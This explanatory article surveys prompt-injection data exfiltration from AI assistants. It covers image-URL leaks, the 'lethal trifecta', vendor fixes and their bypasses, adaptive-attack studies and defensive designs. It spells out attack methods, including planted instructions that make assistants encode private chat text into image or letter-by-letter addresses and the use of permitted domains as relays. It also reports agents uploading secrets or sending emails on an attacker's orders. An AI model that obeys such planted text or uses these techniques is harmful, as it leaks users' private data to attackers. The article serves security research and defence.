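# Prompt-injection data exfiltration: fixable bug or inherent limitation of language models?

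## How hidden instructions make an AI assistant leak data

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of AI system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. The attacker writes text that the model later processes and treats as instructions. The attack is "indirect" when the text arrives in content that the assistant reads for its user, such as an email, a web page or a shared file. Attackers can use prompt injection for data exfiltration, the unauthorised sending of private data to an outside party. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page, and a hidden sentence on the page makes the assistant send parts of the user's conversation to the attacker's server.

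Since 2023, researchers have reported leaks of this kind to OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and many other companies. The companies have patched some leaks and closed other reports as out of scope or intended behaviour. People who argue over those decisions often disagree about whether the leaks are ordinary bugs that a company can fix or a consequence of how language models work.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

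A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In a typical assistant, the application builds this sequence by joining the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and outside content that the software has fetched. Developers can add markers to show where the outside content begins, but the markers are also tokens, and nothing forces the model to respect them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) attributes the vulnerability to the fact that many applications mix instructions and third-party data in one context and cannot reliably preserve the boundary between them.

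Prompt injection is about as old as the applications it targets. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who has found and reported leaks in many AI products, writes in *Trust No AI* (2024) that the company Preamble discovered the attack and reported it privately to OpenAI in May 2022. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models and has kept a running list of these leaks, named it later that year after SQL injection. In that older attack, a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command, and the database runs part of the input as a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the input to the database separately. Rehberger accepts the comparison only up to a point. He writes that developers have precise guidance to follow for SQL injection but none for prompt injection.

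Prompt injection is easy to confuse with jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its maker's rules, for instance by writing out a recipe for napalm. Jailbreaking mostly embarrasses the vendor, whereas in an indirect injection the user is the victim and may never see the text that caused the harm. Willison complained in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss injection as somebody else's problem. The difference also matters for defence, since training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little against an instruction to forward an email, which is an ordinary task for an assistant.

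### The image leak of 2023

In late March 2023, the software engineer Roman Samoilenko found a way to get private text out of ChatGPT through an image. Rehberger found the same leak independently a few days later, as he recounts in *ChatGPT Plugins*. The leak relied on Markdown, a notation for formatting plain text. A line of Markdown can contain the web address of an image, and ChatGPT's web page displayed the image whenever the model's answer included such a line.

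The attack that Samoilenko, in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, described runs as follows.

1. The user copies some text from the attacker's website and pastes it into ChatGPT. A script on the website has added an instruction to the copied text. (Ordinary software, plus a careless user.)
2. ChatGPT's application adds the pasted text to the conversation and passes the whole sequence to the model. (Ordinary software.)
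3. The model follows the planted instruction. It takes something from the conversation, such as the user's last message, and writes out an image address on the attacker's server with that text attached to the end. (The model.)
4. The web page recognises an image address in the answer, and the user's browser requests the picture from the attacker's server. Nobody has to click on anything. (Ordinary software.)
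5. The attacker's server records the request in its log, including the full address and the private text inside it. It sends back a transparent image one pixel wide, so the user sees almost nothing. (Ordinary software.)

Only the third step depends on the model. The model only wrote a line of text; the browser contacted the attacker's server because it treated that line like any other image address.

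The same instruction could leak data once and fail the next time, because ChatGPT's output varies from one run to the next. Samoilenko could extract a user's earlier messages or code fairly easily, but had much more trouble with passwords and access keys. An instruction could also ask for the invisible image in every later answer, so a single careless paste could keep leaking the conversation. He wrote that the attack exploited no vulnerability and merely combined a set of tricks, and he argued in the same document that OpenAI should stop ChatGPT from replying with images at all.

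Rehberger then showed that the attack could work without the user pasting anything. Microsoft's Bing Chat could read the web page that the user had open, so a comment or an advertisement on that page could carry the instruction. In his demonstration, described in Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, the planted text took effect at once but delayed the image for two turns of conversation. The attacker's server then received a summary that included a secret from elsewhere on the page.

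### The lethal trifecta

Willison calls the three conditions that together make such thefts possible the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of them would have stopped Samoilenko's attack. If the user had typed every word of the conversation, no planted instruction would have reached the model. If the conversation had contained nothing private, the attacker would have logged a request for an image and learned nothing from it. If ChatGPT's page had blocked images from unknown servers, the model would still have followed the instruction and written the image address, but the private text would have stayed on the user's screen.

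Microsoft chose the last of these remedies for Bing Chat. Rehberger reported the leak on 8 April 2023, and on 15 June the company told him it had fixed it. When he repeated his tests, he could no longer reproduce the leak, at least partly because of a Content Security Policy, a browser rule that limits where a page may load images and other content from. The policy used an allow-list (a list of the only permitted addresses), and the few entries he could see were Bing's own. SecurityWeek reported in December 2023 that OpenAI had at first described the behaviour as a feature that it did not plan to address. OpenAI began to restrict it that month.

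Vendors understandably focus on blocking the ways data can get out, since removing either of the first two conditions often means removing the product. People want an assistant that can read their email, which contains private data and can include text from any stranger. A leak can also expose more private data now that assistants remember more. In 2025, Rehberger's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, published on Embrace The Red, showed that a document's author could extract a user's past chats as well as the current one, because ChatGPT placed information from past chats in the model's input.

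An image address is only one exfiltration channel, meaning any route by which an assistant's output or actions can carry data out. Rehberger lists several more. Messaging programs such as Slack and Discord automatically fetch previews of links, which sends the link's address, and any data inside it, to the server at that address. A clickable link does the same once the user clicks. Assistants that can use tools have more routes. One demonstration used a planted instruction to steal a user's email through a plugin for the automation service Zapier. In another, text on a web page caused a ChatGPT plugin to make private code repositories public, so that the attacker could read them. Willison thinks the ways a tool could leak data are almost limitless. He warns in particular against users connecting tools from different suppliers, because no single vendor then controls the combination.

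### Two meanings of "fixed"

Deciding whether these leaks are a fixable bug or an inherent limitation means answering two questions. Can developers stop the model from following planted instructions? If not, can they stop the data from leaving?

A root-cause fix would stop the model from obeying planted instructions at all. Calling a model fixed in this sense is a claim about every possible way to phrase an instruction, and no one can test them all. Developers can measure how often a particular set of attacks succeeds, and lowering that rate helps, but an attacker can keep rewording the instruction until something works. Willison criticized filtering products said to catch 95% of attacks, writing that in web security "95% is very much a failing grade".

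The second question allows a different sort of answer because it concerns deterministic controls, which are rules that ordinary software enforces without relying on a model's judgement. Microsoft's policy permits or blocks a server regardless of how persuasive the planted text is, and an outsider can check this by rerunning the old attack. But the claim is much narrower, covering only one channel in one product. Rehberger had to report the image leak separately for Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude, Google Bard, GitHub Copilot Chat and at least six other systems, and OpenAI's first checks on image addresses left its mobile apps exposed. In May 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported a finding by the security company Permiso that ChatGPT's page still automatically fetched images whose addresses came from a web page the assistant had just summarised. Permiso presented this mainly as a phishing risk.

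So a company can truthfully say it has fixed a leak even though the model still follows planted instructions as readily as before. The fix protects the user only against that way of stealing data, and an attacker who can no longer use it may still be able to falsify the summary.

This is also why the people involved do not divide neatly into a "bug" camp and a "limitation" camp. Rehberger says that prompt injection has no deterministic fix, but he thanked Microsoft for closing the Bing Chat leak and publicly pressed OpenAI to do the same. Willison says that nobody knows how to prevent injection with complete reliability, but he also wrote, in *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details* (2024), that all chat interfaces should lock down Markdown images. The companies do not necessarily disagree about the root cause either. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach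 to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes for Google's AI security team that this is not a problem one solves and moves on from. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much a company should do to protect its users in the meantime.

### Attacks outside research

Almost all the leaks described so far are demonstrations by researchers who reported them. There is less evidence of criminals stealing data this way, although there is more in 2026 than before.

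The largest count of planted instructions comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected servers for phrases typical of prompt injection, then checked the matches by hand. They confirmed about 15,400 planted instructions. Only 13 aimed at data exfiltration. Nine of those asked for the assistant's standing instructions, and the other four asked for other secrets. Attempts to make an AI system produce garbage were far more common. Many site owners were defending themselves, with roughly 4,100 instructions trying to keep AI systems from reusing content and 3,100 trying to expose automated visitors. The researchers also tested whether such instructions work, in 5,200 trials on 13 models. Smaller models complied in up to 8% of cases when they received a page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate fell to around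 1% or less.

Google reported similar findings in April 2026. Its researchers found a small number of attempts at data theft, most of them crude, and little sign that attackers had adopted the methods researchers published in 2025. But malicious instructions of all kinds rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The two studies are not fully independent, since both drew mainly on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and both began by searching for known phrases. Neither covered mailboxes or private files. They are good evidence that few people plant data-stealing instructions on the open web, but they provide very little evidence about attackers who email a chosen victim.

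Security companies, which sell protection against such attacks, describe a somewhat more serious threat. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, reported in March 2026 that malicious websites were already using injection, and listed leakage of sensitive information among the aims it had seen. Some attackers want money more than data. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In July, the email security company Proofpoint reported in *Notes from Underground* that sellers on closed criminal forums were developing and advertising injection tools, with planted calendar invitations among the techniques on offer. This is evidence that criminals intend to use such tools and are investing in them, but not yet that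 they have stolen anything with them.

Planted instructions can reach an assistant through a supplier that its user already trusts and pays. In December 2026, a developer using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool through an AI agent began to receive error messages written for the agent. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the messages contained instructions to send back the computer's login name, its public internet address, the agent's task and the instructions it was working under. The developer found a valid security certificate for Alibaba's own domain, so the text very probably came from the service itself. Alibaba Cloud called the messages a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would no longer deliver such measures as prompts. The developer sent nothing, and there is no sign that any agent complied.

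## Can a model learn to ignore planted instructions?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, doubts that prompt injection will ever have a root-cause fix. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, explained why in a December 2025 blog post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

### The case that the weakness is inherent

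David C begins by explaining why parameterised queries, the standard defence against SQL injection, work. A database engine carries out instructions but only stores or looks up data. Once the developer passes the input as data, the engine can never run it as an instruction, however the attacker words it.

A language model does not separate instructions from data. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, and any part of that text can influence the prediction. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. If a CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the applicant, that text reaches the model in the same form as the recruiter's request. Developers can train models to prioritize the real instructions, or mark which parts of the input are data. He regards both as attempts to add a distinction to a technology that does not make one,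 and concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

David C suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, which is security engineers' name for a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to limit what a tricked model can do. If they cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he adds, a language model may be the wrong tool.

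The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first among attacks on applications built on language models. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor who works for Pillar Security, called the problem unsolved at a conference in June 2026. Unsolved is a weaker claim than unsolvable, and Fogel spoke of what defenders must do until models and the software around them can firmly separate instructions from data.

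The US standards institute, NIST, has helped to measure the problem through its AI centre, CAISI. CAISI researchers co-wrote Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), a report on a large public competition in indirect injection. The security company Gray Swan led the work, and the other co-authors came from the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

### What the argument proves

David C's argument shows that nothing in a language model's design guarantees a boundary between instructions and data, but a model may still be able to learn one. Models have no built-in division between French and English either, yet they learn to keep the two apart. The input also contains the information a model would need, because applications put tags around the user's request, the model's own reasoning and any text that a tool has fetched, and they can prevent outsiders from writing genuine tags.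 In principle, training could teach a model to obey only text inside the right tags. David C himself writes only that a permanent problem is "very possible", and he offers no proof.

The comparison with French and English has a weakness, since nobody gains from disguising one as the other. A learned boundary might hold for ordinary text but fail for text written to cross it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines the internals of models to see whether this happens.

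To measure whom a model treats as the speaker, the researchers wrapped passages of ordinary web text in five different tags, including the user's tag and the tag for text fetched by a tool. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. But when the researchers put real users' messages inside the tool tag, the classifier still gave a probability of 76–88%, depending on the model, that the text was the user's. In all four models, text that sounded like a user produced internal activity much like that of text inside the user's tag.

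Attackers can exploit this. Ye and colleagues added fake reasoning, written in the style of a model's private working notes, to harmful requests, and the attack succeeded 61% of the time on average. When they had another model rephrase the reasoning to remove that style but keep the argument, the success rate fell to 10%. Absurd justifications, such as permission that depended on the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%).

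Those attacks were jailbreaks. To study data exfiltration, the researchers gave an agent access to a file of secrets and asked it to summarise a web page that contained a command to upload the file. They kept the command the same and varied the text around it, for example by stating that the user had written it. In 1,000 attempts, the rate at which the agent uploaded the file rose from 2% when the classifier rated the command as least like a user's words to 70% when it rated the command as most like them.

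The paper's experiments support the claim that the tested models do not make the distinction reliably. Willison took the paper as confirmation that models cannot make it at all, which goes beyond this evidence. Ye and colleagues list as an open question how design and training could produce a firm boundary. They mention several attempts to mark a token's source in its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. An attacker could not forge such a mark by writing text, but the style of the text might still outweigh it, as it outweighed genuine tags in their experiments.

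### Published defences against attackers who adapt

Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injection mainly by recognising attacks from their training. Such a model would do well on a list of known attacks but badly against an attacker who keeps changing the wording. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, had already found this pattern in 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaking.

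The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. They had typically tested them against fixed lists of attacks, or automated attacks not adapted to the specific defence. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead repeatedly tried an attack, scored the result and revised the wording. They automated this process in several ways, including reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of their attacks succeeded.

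Spotlighting adds markers that separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside content. On a fixed set of attacks, success rates were as low as 1%, but adaptive attacks raised them above 95% for both defences. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, adaptive attacks raised the rate from 2% to 96%. The researchers also attacked four detectors, separate models that screen text for attacks, and got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful attacks contained nothing obviously malicious and presented the attacker's task as a routine step that company policy required. A detector strict enough to block them would also block a good deal of legitimate text.

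Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers generous conditions, including ample computing power and, against the detectors, access to the confidence score. They tested whether anyone could break a defence but did not study the resources needed, so their percentages are a poor guide to how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. Nor do the results show that training cannot work. The researchers note that image-recognition models became meaningfully more robust when developers kept generating fresh attacks during training, at least against attacks of the same kind.

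### Training with an automated attacker

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar idea applied to language models. The company used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model to hijack the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker model proposes an injection and receives a simulated record of the agent's response, including private reasoning that outsiders cannot see. It can then revise the injection several times before the final attempt. One of its emails led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained the agent to resist attacks found this way, but wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

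The results had become much stronger by July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a newer attacker model trained alongside a group of defending models, so that each side had to keep improving. In a copy of the test environments from Dziemian and colleagues, GPT-Red's attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red had produced attacks that rely on fake reasoning, much like those of Ye and colleagues. These succeeded against GPT-5.1 at rates reaching 95% or more, but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of general ability.

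This is good evidence that training can remove much of a weakness that looked structural. It doesn't show whether the newer models keep better track of where text comes from or just recognise more kinds of attack. That matters because only a model that tracks the source would also resist attacks unlike any in its training.

OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which come from the user. It failed on 3.77% of indirect attacks, the kind that matter in data theft, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports a rate of 0.21% for the newer model. Attackers do better when they can try repeatedly. On a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,810 attacks, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6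 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's models have also improved. In May 2026, according to VentureBeat, attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against the next model, Opus 5, across 129 browser scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

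### Tests in which no attack succeeded

In 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his AI assistant and make it leak a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had a short list of rules, such as never revealing credentials because of something in an email. Willison wrote that the result matched his impression that training had made injection much harder, but that 6,000 failures don't guarantee safety against a more sophisticated attacker.

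Opus 4.6 resisted planted instructions far better in one setting than in another. In Anthropic's own tests, as reported by VentureBeat, all 200 attacks failed when the model worked in a constrained coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

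Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains the strongest result so far. Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, replaces most permission requests with automatic checks. Software scans fetched text for signs of injection, and a classifier allows or blocks each action. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 injection scenarios ten times each, with aims such as data theft and financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 or Sonnet 5. Attempts succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's rival product, with Codex's automatic reviewer switched on.

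This is probably due more to the Claude models themselves than to auto mode. Without auto mode or any other added safeguard, attacks on them succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode's classifier had almost nothing left to stop. In a separate, more direct test of the classifier, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

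Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote that the company should have called its article "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison replied that he would love to be proved wrong about the danger, but wanted more independent confirmation first. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes a later attack by Rehberger that beat auto mode in three or four out of five runs. However, Willison accepted a reader's objection that this was not classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website.

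### Why 99% can be a failing grade

In September 2025, The Economist argued that people who build on AI should work like Victorian engineers, who overbuilt because they could not trust the quality of their iron. Willison (2025) objected that this approach does not suit security, where "99% is a failing grade". Unlike a load on bad iron, an attacker searches for the weak spot.

Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a defence stops 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, so an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. The attacker may be able to make 300 attempts by sending one email to 300 people.

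By the same reasoning, a perfect test score does not rule out a low rate of successful attacks. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in 720 independent attempts is (1 − *p*)<sup>720</sup>. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.4%, so the auto-mode test rules out higher rates with 95% confidence. At a rate of 0.4%, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 98% chance (1 − 0.996<sup>1000</sup>) of succeeding at least once.

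The 0.4% is an upper bound, not an estimate. A clean score would also be likely if the true rate were 0.01%, and at that rate 1,000 attempts would have only about a 10% chance of producing at least one success. The true rate for attacks of this kind could even be zero.

However, the ceiling is valid only if the attempts were independent, and Trajectory Labs ran each of its 72 scenarios ten times. If all ten runs of a scenario always ended the same way, the test would in effect contain only 72 observations, and the ceiling would rise to about 4%. Older results suggest that repeated attempts are related. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Independent attempts would have succeeded about 38% of the time within ten and 99% within 100.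 So an attacker gains less from repetition than if attempts were independent, and has more reason to try something different.

The ceiling from a fixed test applies only to attacks like those in the test, so it reveals little about an attacker who tries something different. The attacks in the auto-mode evaluation had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not among those tested. An attacker who wanted to steal from users of Opus 5 would practise on Opus 5. OpenAI showed how effective such practice can be when it set GPT-Red against an AI-run vending machine in its own office. GPT-Red refined its attacks on a simulated copy, then achieved all three of its goals on the real machine, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. An attacker who rehearses like this makes most of the failed attempts in private, where the victim's monitoring cannot detect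 them.

How low the attack success rate must be depends on how much damage one successful attack could do. Willison advises against deploying any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. Anthropic writes that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to live systems.

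## Does closing the exits count as a fix?

Willison's design advice assumes that the model will sometimes obey a planted instruction. In *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, he argues that the only reliable way to prevent data theft is therefore to remove one element of the lethal trifecta, and that the route for sending data out is generally the easiest to remove.

Untrusted text is harder to keep out because it can arrive by unexpected routes. The security company Zenity Labs showed that a customer's support email, automatically copied into a company's task tracker, could make the programming tool Cursor leak an access key. Cursor's developer replied that users should connect it only to sources with trusted content. Willison considered that difficult because attackers can leave text in so many places.

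### Lists of permitted sites

A Content Security Policy or an allow-list checks which domain a request goes to but not who can read the data once it arrives, so it fails when a permitted domain will store or forward data for anyone.

The email app Superhuman allowed images from docs.google.com. That domain also hosts Google Forms, which can record data in the address of a request. A planted email could make Superhuman's assistant copy dozens of sensitive messages into an attacker's form. Rehberger used Microsoft's Azure storage in the same way in his 2025 attack on ChatGPT's chat history. ChatGPT accepted image addresses on the Azure domain, where anyone can open an account and read the log of requests to it.

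Some lists of allowed domains contained plain mistakes. The default list for Google's programming tool Antigravity included webhook.site, a service that lets people record incoming requests. Salesforce's policy still permitted a domain the company had let expire, so researchers registered it and received customer data there.

Anthropic's case is harder to blame on carelessness. Its agent Claude Cowork could contact only a short list of domains, but one of them hosted Anthropic's own API, which other software uses to access Claude and customers can use to upload files. The security company PromptArmor planted instructions containing an attacker's access key, and the agent uploaded the victim's files to the attacker's account. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* had already described theft through the same file service, and Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* used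 it against an ordinary Claude session with no connected tools. A list of allowed domains cannot block the attacker's account without also blocking the user's when both are at the same address.

A permitted site can also pass data on. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that began when the victim clicked a link to Microsoft's own website. The link contained instructions for Copilot to search the victim's email and put a message's title into an image address. Microsoft's software converted such images into harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished its answer. By then, the browser had already requested the image.

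The Content Security Policy would have blocked a request to the attacker's server, but it allowed requests to Bing. Bing's image search accepts the address of a picture, and Bing's servers then fetch it, outside the reach of the browser's policy. The browser sent the stolen title to Bing, which forwarded it to the attacker. As Taler points out, the attack needed all three flaws: the instructions in the link, the late conversion and the forwarding by Bing. Microsoft has patched it.

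OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two more objections to lists of trusted sites. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request can start at a trusted domain and end at the attacker's. A strict list also produces frequent warnings, which people may learn to click through. OpenAI therefore checks the exact address.

### Checks on individual addresses

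OpenAI introduced its first address check, url_safe, in December 2023. When an answer contained an image, ChatGPT's web page checked the image's address with an OpenAI server before displaying the image. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* reports that the check rejected an address with a person's email attached. Rehberger then tried 36 addresses on his own site, one for each letter and digit. Nine passed, which let him leak the word "hi" in two requests. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) reported another way past the check, which OpenAI had not resolved when the advisory was published.

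Agents that browse for themselves created a separate problem. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes an attack in which a planted email told ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to add names and addresses from the inbox to a URL and open it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer had no suspicious traffic to inspect. A simple version of the attack worked about half the time, and more often when the email sounded urgent and the URL resembled a staff directory. According to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025), OpenAI received the report on 18 June 2025 and patched the flaw in early August.

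OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from adding data to the addresses it opened. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack that got around this by supplying a ready-made address for every letter and digit. ChatGPT spelled out the stolen text by opening the matching addresses one after another, without altering any. Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

Under a stricter rule that OpenAI explained in January 2026, an agent may automatically load an address only if OpenAI's crawler, a program that scans public web pages, has already recorded it. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so an address it has recorded is unlikely to contain a user's secret. For any other address, ChatGPT looks for a different site or warns the user before loading it.

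This rule blocks the original image attack, but an attacker can still learn something from which public address the agent opens. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that a blog with 36 indexed pages has enough addresses to assign one to each letter of the alphabet, and that OpenAI's paper acknowledges the problem. Rehberger called the rule a significant improvement but wrote that the leak was "not a solved problem".

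Anthropic had a similar rule for web_fetch, the tool Claude uses to open web pages. Claude could open an address that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned, but it could not construct a new one. Ayush Paul found a loophole in that the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched (Willison, 2026). He built a site that told AI assistants to identify their user by following links letter by letter, and obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the loophole by stopping the tool from following such links. It paid no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally.

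### How much a choice of address can leak

When an assistant can choose among *N* permitted addresses, each request can carry log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits, so *k* requests can distinguish *N*<sup>*k*</sup> possible secrets. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, or about 20 bits, so with 100 permitted addresses, three requests are enough to leak one.

Rehberger suggested two ways to make this harder. ChatGPT could store each page for a few minutes, so that a repeated request would never reach the attacker's server, or it could refuse to open the same address twice in a session. Either way, the attacker would see each address at most once, so the number of distinguishable secrets would fall to *N*(*N* − 1)…(*N* − *k* + 1).

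| Permitted addresses | Bits per request | Requests for a six-digit code | Requests without repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 6 | 8 |
| 36 | 5.2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 2 | 2 for 99.9% of codes |

The proposals would do more to limit large thefts. If an attacker has 36 addresses and the agent can request each only once, the order of the requests can convey at most about 138 bits, or about 27 random letters and digits. That limit would protect most of a long document, but not a typical password. An attacker with 1,000 indexed pages could still obtain about 1,650 such characters, at least if the requests arrived in order.

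Rehberger mentions another obstacle, which is that requests do not always arrive in order. Radware solved this in ZombieAgent by giving each character a different address for each position in the text. A six-digit code then needs 60 addresses, ten for each position, and the agent never visits the same address twice. Rehberger's proposals would not stop this version, although under OpenAI's current rule the attacker would first have to get all 60 addresses into the crawler's index.

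Limiting the total number of requests would work better. With Radware's scheme, an agent that could open only two addresses would reveal only two of the six digits. In 2023, Rehberger similarly proposed that ChatGPT display only one or a handful of images per answer. That limit would probably be workable in a chat window, but a research agent has to open many pages to be useful.

### Lockdown Mode

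OpenAI offers a stricter option, Lockdown Mode, which turns off many of the features that let ChatGPT contact the outside world. OpenAI announced it for organisations in February 2026, in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, and extended it to personal accounts from 4 June. In this mode, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. The mode also disables Deep Research and agent mode, limits images in answers, and stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis. OpenAI says most users do not need it.

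OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, also describes the gaps in this protection. Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In workspaces managed by an organisation, administrators still decide which connected apps the assistant may use. OpenAI advises them to enable actions that change something only if they can confirm that an attacker will not see the result. Planted instructions in an uploaded file or a stored web page can still make ChatGPT's answer wrong. OpenAI also does not guarantee that the mode will prevent data theft, because data could still leave through an enabled app or an unforeseen combination of features.

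The security company Check Point found such a way out in ChatGPT's web page preview. The preview ran in a sandbox, an isolated area meant to keep the page from contacting other sites without the user's consent. ChatGPT intercepted direct attempts to open a popup, but the sandbox's own settings still allowed popups. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), the researchers placed a second frame inside the preview and used it to open a popup that the sandbox didn't restrict. The popup could send out the conversation, and in the desktop app this required no click. OpenAI patched the flaw on 18 September 2026.

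A company can only close the exits it knows about. In March, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reported a hidden path to the internet from the supposedly isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without asking for approval. Those emails could contain images from outside servers, so opening one could send data to an attacker. Some exits are in another company's software. PromptArmor found that link previews exposed the agent OpenClaw by default when people used it through Telegram.

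### Designs that keep planted text away from decisions

Another approach leaves the exits open and restricts what untrusted text can make an agent do with them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six designs that enforce this to different degrees.

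In the simplest design, the model only matches a user's request to an action on a fixed list, such as showing a link to the latest order. It never sees the result, so nothing in the result can influence it, but the assistant can do little more than a menu of those actions could.

A more flexible design makes the agent commit to a plan before it reads anything from outside. Suppose a user asks it to send today's schedule to her boss. The agent plans two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the boss, and software prevents it from adding others. Malicious instructions in a calendar entry then cannot make the agent email a stranger, though they can still change the contents of the email to the boss.

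Willison proposed a further separation in 2023. One model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while a second model reads the text but has no tools. The second model's answers go into labelled containers, and the first model can pass a container to a tool without reading its contents. This keeps planted instructions away from the model that makes decisions. But if the second model is asked to find an email address in a document, planted text could make it return the attacker's address, and the first model would then send the data there.

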